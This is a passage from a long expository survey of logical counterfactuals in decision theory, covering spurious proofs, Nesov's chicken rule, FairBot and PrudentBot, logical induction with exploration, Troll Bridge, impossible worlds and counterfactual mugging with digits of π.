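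In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, credits Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs threaten UDT. His example is an agent that checks any proof it is given and acts on it if valid. A malicious person who chooses the proofs can steer this agent into a bad choice without telling it anything false.

### Why the order of the search matters

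Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies an agent that treats both bills the same way. For each bill, it searches for a proof of how much it would get by taking that bill, and stores the first figure it finds. It then takes the bill with the higher figure.

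This agent can still wrongly take the $5. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA also proves that the agent does not take the $10, and therefore that if it takes the $10, it gets 0, or any other amount. If the agent tests 0 first for the $10 bill, it stores 0 and takes the $5. So if PA can prove that the agent searches in this order, PA proves "if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent takes the $5, and so the agent does take it.

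The argument depends on this information about the order. Without it, one could swap the bills and prove the same way that the agent takes the $10, so PA would be inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen shows that only the first figure the agent tests for each action matters. Suppose it stores a wrong figure for some action. PA can also prove the right figure, and the two together imply that the agent doesn't take that action. Every figure for the action then has a proof, so the agent would have stored the first one it tested. For the two bills, with possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 and ties going to the $10, the results are:

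| First figure tested for the $5 | First figure tested for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 5 or 10 | 0 | $5 |
| Any | 5 or 10 | $10 |

The agent in the top row is right by luck. It proves, spuriously, that taking the $5 would pay nothing.

With code this simple, an agent that trusted the shortest proof would take the $10. But Demski and Garrabrant note that one can rewrite the universe so that it does exactly the same thing but is harder to predict. The legitimate proof then has to work through the complicated code, while the spurious proof can bypass it and hardly gets any longer.

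### Taking any action one can prove one won't take

Slepnev had already described a repair in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which he credits jointly to Vladimir Nesov. The agent uses a formal system such as PA and has three steps:

1. If the system proves that A does not return some action a, return a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a payoff u for which the system proves "if A returns a, then U returns u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
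3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had worked it out a few months earlier, as a rule to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The rule is meant to prevent proofs that the agent won't take some action. Such a proof would lead the agent to take that action, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves only true statements, so it has no such proofs and the agent never has to use the rule.

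Slepnev tests the agent, A, on Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The program U runs A once to decide whether to fill box B and again to see which boxes A takes. U's code alone is enough to prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000.

Suppose the system also proved that taking one box pays $42. The payoff cannot be both $42 and $1,000,000, so the system would prove that A does not take one box. The first step of A's program would then make it take one box, so the system would be unsound. If the system is sound, A therefore finds only the correct payoff for each of the two choices, and it takes one box. By the same reasoning, A takes the $10 bill and cooperates with an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

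An earlier version of the theory limited the length of the proofs. Slepnev disliked this because the limit was an arbitrary number that nobody could derive from the decision problem. A reader suggested dismissing a conditional as "silly" if the easiest way to prove it is to disprove its "if" part. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. The new rule doesn't need to distinguish silly conditionals from serious ones.

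It also comes close to defining a logical counterfactual. Since the system never proves that the agent won't take action a, adding "A returns a" to its axioms causes no contradiction. One commenter took the resulting theory as a description of the world in which the agent takes that action, but soon found the idea less interesting. Replacing the agent, everywhere it occurs, with an equivalent program that the system cannot analyze would have much the same effect. But this requires already knowing where the agent occurs, which is a large part of what the method was supposed to determine.

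Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of the kind in the table need some form of the rule. The only search order that guarantees the best result in every universe tests the highest possible payoff first for every action. If the agent starts with a lower payoff for any action, there is some universe in which that action has the highest payoff and the agent doesn't take it. Testing the highest payoff first has the same effect as Nesov's rule. If an agent using this order could prove that it won't take some action, it would assign that action the highest payoff, then take either that action or another assigned the same payoff. The result assumes that PA can prove the true payoff of every action.

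Benson-Tilsen is not happy with this conclusion, because the repaired agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. The agent might also delete the rule from its own code if it could, in which case it is not reflectively consistent. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal.

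### Evaluating oneself and evaluating a rock

Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has no separate rule of this kind and doesn't need one, because it tests the best outcome first for every policy.

Suppose the algorithm is choosing for itself and returns π because PA has proved "if A returns π, then E returns o". Since A has returned π and PA is sound, E returns o. If PA could prove a better outcome for some policy, the search would have stopped earlier, so the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove for any policy.

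This supplies the missing step in the retro blackmail argument. If PA had proved that paying leads to 0, the agent would have paid and lost $100 million, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has no such protection. It rejects the $10 because of a conditional about taking the $10, and rejecting it makes the antecedent false, so the conditional is vacuously true.

Soares and Fallenstein also conclude that there is no policy PA can prove the agent won't choose, which is slightly too strong. If Refuse comes before Pay on the list, the search stops at its first check. PA can verify this, so it proves that the agent doesn't pay. The proof is harmless because the search is already over.

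The protection disappears when the algorithm evaluates a different program. Soares and Fallenstein consider one that always returns Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA easily proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If Med comes before High on the list, the algorithm names Med as the best policy. This answer does not invalidate the proof, because the program returns Low regardless of the algorithm's answer.

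Soares and Fallenstein wanted to define the best policy available to any agent in any environment, but their algorithm does this only for an agent that runs it. It can't be used to determine what a CDT agent, or a person, should have done instead. They ask how complex a program must be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose differently, and whether that question makes sense for a rock with "Low" written on it. They also doubt that logical implication is the right way to define counterfactuals.

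### An implication that misleads the agent about itself

Even an agent that evaluates only itself can go wrong in a world where PA cannot prove the true payoffs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes such a world. Action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

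Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so action 1 seems to be worth 10, but a consistent PA cannot prove that action 1 pays 10. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that action 1 pays 10, so the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Action 1 can therefore pay 10 only if PA is consistent, and a proof in PA that it pays 10 would give PA a proof of its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA has no such proof, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

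PA can formalise this whole argument, so it proves that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent, and hence that the agent gets 0 if it takes action 1. PA cannot prove that the agent won't take action 1, so this conditional does not come from refuting its antecedent, and Nesov's rule does not apply. By a similar argument, Slepnev's agent would also take action 2.

The example was meant to challenge Scott Garrabrant's informal conjecture that proof length could separate real counterfactuals from spurious ones. It also suggests that using implication goes wrong because the agent treats taking action 1 as proof that arithmetic is inconsistent, even though its choice should not affect whether arithmetic is consistent. An EDT agent makes a similar mistake when it treats refusing the XOR blackmailer as evidence of termites.

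### Programs that read each other's code

When Slepnev published his model, it could handle a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs with identical payoffs. Programs with different code were harder, and he had "no foothold at all" in games with unequal payoffs. Löb's theorem, which leads the agent to the wrong choice in the five-and-ten problem, later helped with programs whose code differed.

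*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a one-shot game between programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had proposed a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Such a program can't be exploited, but two of them defect against each other if their code differs in any way. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever ends.

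Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, it never cooperates with a defector. When two FairBots meet, it seems that they could equally well both cooperate or both defect. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Then:

1. By the definition of FairBot, □B → A and □A → B.
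2. So if PA proves both A and B, both are true.
3. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B.
4. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both programs find the proofs they are looking for, so both cooperate. Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The programs cooperate because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation and defects only if it finds none. They can be written in different languages and, within limits, can even use different formal systems. They don't need an oracle, because a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

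FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. PrudentBot avoids this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates. The first is a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The second is a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects, and it can use a slightly stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

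One can work out how such programs will behave without searching for any proofs, using a branch of logic that studies □ itself. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) applies the same technique to proof-based UDT. Suppose action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5, and the agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so pays 10. Let p be "the agent takes action 1". The payoff is 10 exactly when p is true, so the agent's code amounts to

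p ↔ □(p → p).

PA certainly proves p → p, so p is true and the agent takes action 1.

One objection to logical decision theories is that they don't explain when two different programs count as linked. FairBot partly answers this objection, because the link between programs of this type is a theorem, and the programs need not be copies. But FairBot's choice depends only on whether it finds a proof, so it can't use the information that an opponent matches its choice 80% of the time.

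Barasz and colleagues describe provability as a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning, but FairBot does very little counterfactual reasoning. It never considers what would happen if it defected. It looks for a proof of what its opponent actually does and responds by a rule that its designers chose, without comparing payoffs. Barasz and colleagues also could not find a satisfactory sense in which any such program is optimal. For any program, there could be an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. They say their results do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because the results require perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impossibly long computations.

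PrudentBot comes closer to evaluating a counterfactual when it checks how its opponent would treat a defector. This check supposes nothing false, because it looks at how the opponent plays against a different program that really does defect. Benson-Tilsen notes that a UDT agent could likewise evaluate its actions by considering other programs in its place. This gives the right payoffs in a universe where the payoff depends only on the action taken. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, replacing only the agent with a program that defects leaves the twin cooperating, so defection looks better, as it does to a CDT agent.

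## Defining logical counterfactuals by probability, learning or impossible worlds

Agents that search for proofs can act only on certainties, so they can't handle a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a version of UDT for such problems would rank each policy by its expected utility, conditional on the logical statement that the agent's program returns that policy. The agent would then need probabilities for statements about what programs return, including false ones.

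### A market in unproved sentences

A standard Bayesian agent is certain of every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that can be unsure about mathematics. It assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as that of Peano Arithmetic (PA), and refines these probabilities over time. The sentences include claims about the outputs of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities.

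The algorithm works like a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. The traders are programs that buy and sell by rules they can compute quickly. A separate process keeps proving sentences, which settles the bets. The algorithm sets each day's prices so that no trader with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits.

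Suppose the traders bet on whether digits far along in π are 7. They can't compute these digits in time, but about one in ten turns out to be a 7. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell one share for each digit and gain an average of 20 cents per share. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, which gives the market sensible odds for facts it has not yet computed.

### Betting on acts the agent never takes

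An agent could use these prices to look up its expected payoff conditional on each action, then take the action with the highest expected payoff. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that this approach fails, and they credit Garrabrant with pointing out why.

The problem arises when an agent chooses between a $5 and a $10 bill. Bets conditional on an action are refunded if the agent doesn't take that action. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses it to hold the expected payoff at $5 for taking the $5 and at about zero for taking the $10. The agent then takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, and its bets about the $10 are refunded. It loses nothing, so it can do the same the next day, and no other trader has enough money to stop it. Some markets that meet Garrabrant and colleagues'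 standard therefore lead the agent to take the $5 forever.

Making the market assign probability 1 to everything already proved could fix this example, since there is a short proof of what the $10 bill pays. But the purpose of using probabilities was to handle problems where the agent has no such proof.

### A small chance of malfunction

The agent could also allow for hardware failure, so that no action has a probability of exactly zero. But in Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent goes right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, so it judges the right path by how badly a damaged agent would do there.

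The rarity of the damage makes no difference, because conditioning divides by the probability of going right, and this cancels out a chance of one in a billion or one in a trillion. The agent therefore has a well-defined figure for an action it never takes when it is working properly, but that figure describes only what happens when the agent is broken. Demski and Garrabrant add that if the agent always goes left because of this figure, it has made a mistake.

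### Trying every action now and then

A working agent that sometimes went right would learn what happens to working agents there. Under "epsilon-exploration", an agent takes each action with at least some small probability ε, for example by taking any action it assigns a probability below ε. The rich trader can no longer hold down the value of the $10, because the agent sometimes takes that bill and the trader then loses its bet. The agent eventually takes the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of cases.

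The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat what it learned while exploring as irrelevant to its ordinary choices.

An agent that explores by trying everything will eventually press a button that destroys the world. Exploration can also mislead the agent, because taking an action unpredictably, as an experiment, may have different results from taking it habitually.

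Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants a guard with too much integrity to steal, and either judges character extremely well or can read the applicant's source code. Everyone in this world occasionally explores. A rare random theft may be profitable, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single lapse is worth punishing. An applicant who concludes that stealing is profitable and makes a habit of it will look unreliable and lose the job.

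A variant of the two bills puts a figure on the mistake. The agent receives the bill it takes, plus a bonus of $100 × p¹⁰⁰⁰, where p is the probability that the market gives to its taking the $5. The predictor is thus no better informed than the agent. If ε is one in a million, the payoffs are:

| The agent's habit | Follows its habit | Explores the other bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the $5** | $104.90 | $109.90 |
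| **Take the $10** | $10 | $5 |

Whatever its habit, the agent observes that taking the $10 bill gets it $5 more, because a single exploration doesn't change p. It therefore learns to take the $10 and loses almost $95 compared with an agent that habitually takes the $5. The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability who tries to imitate the agent. While both cooperate, the agent gets 3 instead of 2 whenever it randomly defects, so it learns to defect. The opponent comes to expect this and defects too, so each gets 1.

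If the predictor could foresee the agent's exploratory actions, the agent would learn the opposite lesson, because she would react to each of them as she reacts to its habitual action. What the agent learns therefore depends on how well others can predict its exploration.

### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues don't assign a reward to any option the agent doesn't choose. Their agent faces a long series of decision problems. In each one, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

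The agent considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a certain reward for it. Oesterheld and colleagues call it a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. **It doesn't overestimate.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. **It has grounds for rejecting hypotheses.** If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. In these tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

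An auction can produce such an agent. In every round the hypotheses bid for control, up to the limit of their wealth. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the reward the agent actually gets. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even a poor one can eventually bid again, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

In the choice between the two bills, the rewards can be scaled to 0.5 and 1. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 1 always keeps its promise. Once its allowance is large enough to win an auction, it earns back what it pays, and the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. A hypothesis on which the $10 pays nothing can't stop the agent from testing the $10, because a low promise doesn't win auctions. In Garrabrant's example, a pessimistic trader could prevent that test forever, but here the agent tests the most optimistic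 claims first. Benson-Tilsen's proof-searching agents needed a similar rule, to try the highest payoff first for every action.

The theory also gives an answer in cases where an agent that knew everything would face a contradiction. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the safe option always pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew what each option was worth would always want the one it wasn't going to take. The inductive agent finds that the second option pays 0 every time it takes it, and settles on the safe one. A causal theorist would say that it passes up a reward of 1 in each round it plays safe, but Oesterheld and colleagues' theory doesn't assign a reward to the option not taken.

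More generally, if one option guarantees at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the limit. So the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as an EDT agent would. But this holds only if the million is there in every round in which the agent takes one box, including the tests. A predictor who goes by the agent's habits wouldn't guarantee that, and the difficulty with the security guard could return.

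When two such agents play each other, the theory allows many outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs, each agent is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1. For any pattern of play that gives both more than 1, some pair of agents settles arbitrarily close to it. Such agents can therefore learn to cooperate, which some standard models of learning rule out, but they can also settle on a pattern barely better than mutual defection.

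The theory is little help with a single decision, because it constrains what an agent does in the limit, over many rounds, and allows it to do anything at first. It also leaves logical counterfactuals undefined, but it shows how an agent could learn to choose well without them, provided the agent meets enough problems of the same kind and can survive its own tests.

### Planning for the worst case

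Infra-Bayesianism, associated mainly with Vanessa Kosoy, addresses a different weakness of learning agents. A Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis that correctly describes its whole environment, but an environment that contains the agent or its predictors may be too complicated to describe fully. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. It corresponds to a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over that set.

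Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against someone who can predict its decisions but not the result of a random device. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Always playing rock is worth −1 in the worst case, while letting the device choose among the three moves is worth 0, so the agent uses the device. It can decide this without an exact model of its opponent.

Learning remains difficult if a mistake can be irreversible. In a discussion of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a 2021 post by Abram Demski, Kosoy says that in some settings learning is clearly possible if there are no such traps. She also notes that infra-Bayesian hypotheses can represent joint beliefs about actions and observations, much as EDT does. Demski thinks that infra-Bayesian agents may cope with problems about logical counterfactuals by discarding hypotheses that do badly, though this would not explain what the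 correct reasoning is.

### Troll Bridge

Demski has in mind a problem devised by Sam Eisenstat, which Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents as a story. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it gets across safely, or take another route worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic, and the agent then gets −10.

In the first version the agent uses PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, and crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can then reason as follows:

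1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Given its code, it must have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
4. Since PA also proves that crossing pays −10, it proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA can check the agent's code and the proof it acted on, so it also proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
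7. So if PA proves P, then P is true.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent finds this proof, sees that the other route has a payoff of 0, and stays off the bridge. The mathematics is close to that of *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where an action also had a high payoff only if PA was consistent.

Refusing to cross isn't obviously wrong for this agent. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe because PA, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, because the agent is certain that crossing would cause an explosion when it should be unsure.

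The second version gives the agent probabilities, so it could take a calculated risk. The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever its logic proves. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses. This is the probabilistic form of Nesov's rule against proofs that one won't take an action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule.

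Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from the other route, so it must have crossed because of the rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore make it true that crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so the agent again never crosses.

Demski's agent refuses to cross the bridge however small the loss from an explosion. An agent that weighed the risk, giving an explosion probability q, would cross if 10(1 − q) − 10q were positive, which means for any q below 1/2. If the loss were only 0.000001 instead of 10, it would cross unless it was almost certain of an explosion. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) also emphasises that Demski's agent refuses whatever its prior beliefs.

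Demski argues that experience doesn't solve the problem either. He considers an agent that uses logical induction and explores at random, facing a troll that also punishes crossings made through exploration. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it discovers the argument against crossing and stops. His post omits the proof for this version, and at least one reader has doubted that it works if a trader who favours crossing starts with most of the money. An agent that learned only from rewards and never reasoned about proofs could keep crossing if it started out expecting the bridge to be safe.

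### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Demski compares the agent to an EDT agent in the smoking case. A hidden fault, here inconsistency, would cause the agent both to cross the bridge and to come to harm. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign of the fault, even though not crossing does nothing to make arithmetic consistent.

One commenter replies that the reasoning looks sensible when restated. An agent that acts only on proofs would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it should not cross.

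Demski replies with an example from chess. A player sees that putting her queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that they would play the next four moves badly, so she decides against it. The commenter points out that such caution can be reasonable if her skill varies from day to day and the move really is evidence of a bad day. Demski concedes this but distinguishes it from a circular case, in which the only reason to think the move foolish is that she would play badly after making it. He finds the proof-based agent's refusal open to debate and the probabilistic agent's completely wrong.

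Another commenter distinguishes two uses of the same conditional. Anyone who knows the agent's code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that the agent's logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the commenter thinks the agent should not use that inference when deciding whether to step onto the bridge.

Defenders of the agent reject this distinction. If PA proves that the agent won't cross, then crossing would make PA inconsistent, so they don't think it's absurd for the agent to treat PA's consistency as depending on its choice. On this view, the troll's test is unfair. Demski agrees that this is the crux, at least for the proof-based agent. A causal theorist has the same disagreement with an EDT agent. The proof can't settle the disagreement, because both sides accept every step.

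The problem also creates a dilemma for agent designers. Nesov's rule prevents the spurious proofs that lead agents to take the $5, but Demski's examples all depend on some version of that rule. Removing it would allow the spurious proofs again, and they arise in far more situations than trolls do.

### Estimates that need not follow proofs

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* proposes that an agent stop deriving counterfactuals from conditionals. Demski's 2021 post works out a version of this in which the agent keeps a separate estimate of what it would get from each action, and does not have to lower this estimate when it proves that the action would turn out badly.

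Suppose the agent's separate estimate for crossing is 10. The argument against crossing assumes that the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and infers that it could have crossed only for a bad reason. But the agent may now have crossed because its estimate was high, which is a good reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. The inference therefore fails, and Löb's theorem does not apply. With no proof that crossing yields −10, the agent's conditional expectation can also be 10.

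Demski wants the two figures to agree in every situation that actually arises. Otherwise, he argues, a bookmaker could sell the agent a set of bets that is sure to lose. The figures would differ only in hypothetical situations, such as the one at the start of the Troll Bridge argument.

It is hard to say what should keep these separate estimates sensible. Demski starts with one requirement, which is that the estimate for the action the agent takes must match what then happens. He tests it on a small Newcomb's problem with $1 in one box and possibly $10 in the other. Before the choice, the agent is equally likely to take one box or both. Traders who hold the prediction fixed and traders who let it vary with the choice give these estimates:

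| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction fixed** | $5 | $6 |
| **Prediction varies with the choice** | $10 | $1 |

The agent takes one box and gets $10, as the second group expected. But nobody observes what taking both boxes would have paid. If the first group has most of the money, the price for taking both boxes moves to $11, and those who bet on $1 lose. The price for taking both boxes can therefore stay higher than the price for taking one, however often the agent plays.

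Refundable bets would avoid this, since the second group is right about whichever action the agent takes. But they also allowed one rich trader to keep the agent taking the $5. Demski suspects that some new kind of conditional bet, which need not follow every proof, could pass all these tests, but as of 2021 he had not constructed one.

### Worlds where mathematics is different

Philosophers studied counterfactuals long before anyone wanted to program them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes them as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities, such as what would have happened if nobody had colonised the Americas. On the usual account, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in those possible worlds where A happens that are most similar to ours.

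There is no possible world in which a fixed program returns anything other than its actual output. On Lewis's account, every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is trivially true, because there is no possible world where the antecedent is true and the consequent is false. Timothy Williamson is a prominent defender of this view, called vacuism. It may be a good theory of what such sentences mean, but it helps a deterministic agent no more than material implication does, since every claim about the outcome of a rejected option comes out true.

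Opponents of vacuism think that some of these conditionals are false. In Daniel Nolan's example, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, secretly succeeds, which is impossible with ruler and compass. It seems false that if this had happened, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. To allow for this, Nolan and others add impossible worlds, in which some truths of logic or mathematics fail. Not everything that follows from a contradiction has to be true in such a world, so most of it can be just like ours. A counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is then true if its consequent holds in the most similar worlds where the antecedent holds.

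This allows the agent's question to have an answer but doesn't determine what it is. An agent that cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma might ask what it would get by defecting. In one impossible world, the shared program returns "defect" on the agent's machine and "cooperate" on the copy's, so the agent gets 3. In another, it returns "defect" on both, and the agent gets 1. The first world differs from ours in only one machine's behaviour, while the second keeps the rule that identical programs return identical outputs. If the first is more similar to ours, the agent should defect, as CDT recommends; if the second is, it should cooperate, as FDT recommends. The answer therefore depends on which similarities matter, which decision theorists already disagreed about.

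An older puzzle has the same structure. Nelson Goodman asked which true facts one may keep when supposing something false, for instance that one had struck a match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* point out that two facts can each be compatible with the supposition but not both together. The room is dark, and it is dark only if I did not strike the match. If I suppose that I struck it, I have to give up one of these. A deterministic agent that will take both boxes has a similar choice among three facts:

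- Its program is C.
- C returns "both boxes".
- The machine does what its program returns.

To suppose that it takes one box, the agent must give up at least one of these facts. If it gives up the first, it is imagining that it was a different program all along. If it gives up the second, it is imagining an impossible world. If it gives up the third, it is imagining a malfunction, as in the cosmic-ray example.

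### Is there anything to find?

Jessica Taylor recommends giving up the first fact. In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she argues that nobody has given a good account of logical counterfactuals and that, in a sense, nobody could, because reasoning far enough about an incoherent world leads to a contradiction. On her replacement, "policy-dependent source code", if the agent had acted differently, its source code would have been different, and so would anything a predictor read in it. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent had taken one box, the predictor would have examined a one-boxing program and filled box B, which involves nothing impossible.

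It is hard to say which other program the agent would have been. Many programs take one box in Newcomb's problem but differ elsewhere, and a predictor might respond to those differences. Taylor accepts that the alternative program is underdetermined. She says this doesn't matter in most decision problems, and that one can sometimes assume a whole family of programs, but she agrees that it leaves a theoretical problem.

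Her other alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, denies that there is a fact about what would have happened. An agent that doesn't yet know its choice can still suppose that it takes an action and reason about what follows, but this doesn't describe another world. One objection in the discussion of *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* is that this approach probably needs something like Nesov's rule to keep each action open, which would make it vulnerable to Troll Bridge.

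Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful. They call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They also note that an FDT agent needs only a narrow range of such judgements, mostly about how a predictor's forecast would change with the agent's output. The comparison with mathematicians helps while an agent is unsure of its output, but it helps less once the agent knows what it will do, because after a conjecture has been proved, mathematicians ask what would follow if it were false only to find errors in the proof.

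Soares and Fallenstein are less confident. They ask which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned a different output, and how that failure would affect other algorithms. They doubt whether these questions are meaningful.

Demski and Garrabrant consider whether the way people set up decision problems creates the illusion that there are correct counterfactuals. Someone who describes the two bills and then tries out different agents has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, leaving a gap that any agent can fill. From outside the problem, that person can easily say what each agent would get. An agent inside the problem can't observe this separation, so there may be no correct counterfactuals for it to discover.

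They think this conclusion still leaves it a mystery how people make good decisions. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, and think she would have to be blind to do it. But she still sees that she would be $5 poorer, and takes the $10. A formal agent can be stuck with equally absurd expectations about taking the $10, and take the $5 because of them. Calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't explain why the person chooses well and the agent doesn't.

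One could avoid the question by evaluating programs instead of acts. Stuart Russell and his colleagues call an agent program boundedly optimal if it does best among the programs that a given machine can run. This comparison uses what each program actually does, so nobody has to suppose that a program returns something else. But the designer who makes the comparison may be predictable too, and Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the same paradoxes can then apply to her choice of design.

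## When to fix a policy: logical facts and other agents

A designer comparing programs, or an updateless agent comparing its own policies, does so at a particular time, knowing some things and not others. For a coin toss, any time before the toss seems suitable. But there is no time before a mathematical fact was settled. And if other parties are also choosing policies, each may want to choose before it knows what the others will do.

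### A digit of π in place of the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π. Omega tells you that it has worked out the 10,000th decimal digit, which is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid in the even case.

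Suppose you haven't worked out the digit and give a probability of q to its being odd. A policy of paying is then worth

q × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100.

At q = 1/2 this is $4,950, as with the coin, and it stays positive as long as q is above about 1%. Once you have computed the digit, q is zero and paying loses you $100.

With a coin, an updateless agent can go back to a prior that gives both sides positive probability. A standard Bayesian prior doesn't allow this for the digit, because it assigns probability 1 to the digit being even from the start. To pay Omega, the agent has to act on beliefs it held before the computation, even though it now has a proof that the other branch is impossible.

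*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* presents a similar case as a programming task. You must write a decision algorithm now, when you can't compute the millionth digit of π, but the algorithm will be able to compute it by the time Omega makes its offer. If you think the digit is equally likely to be even or odd, you will probably want the algorithm to pay even when it can prove that the digit is unfavorable to you.

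### What Omega has to predict

The digit causes a problem for Omega as well. Suppose Omega uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5. To decide whether you get the $10,000, it must determine what you would have done if the digit had been even.

Say your program pays only when the digit is odd. If Omega ran the program unedited, the program would pay, because the digit is odd. Nesov's Omega instead finds the step that tests whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "false", and runs the edited program. The edited program doesn't pay, so you get nothing.

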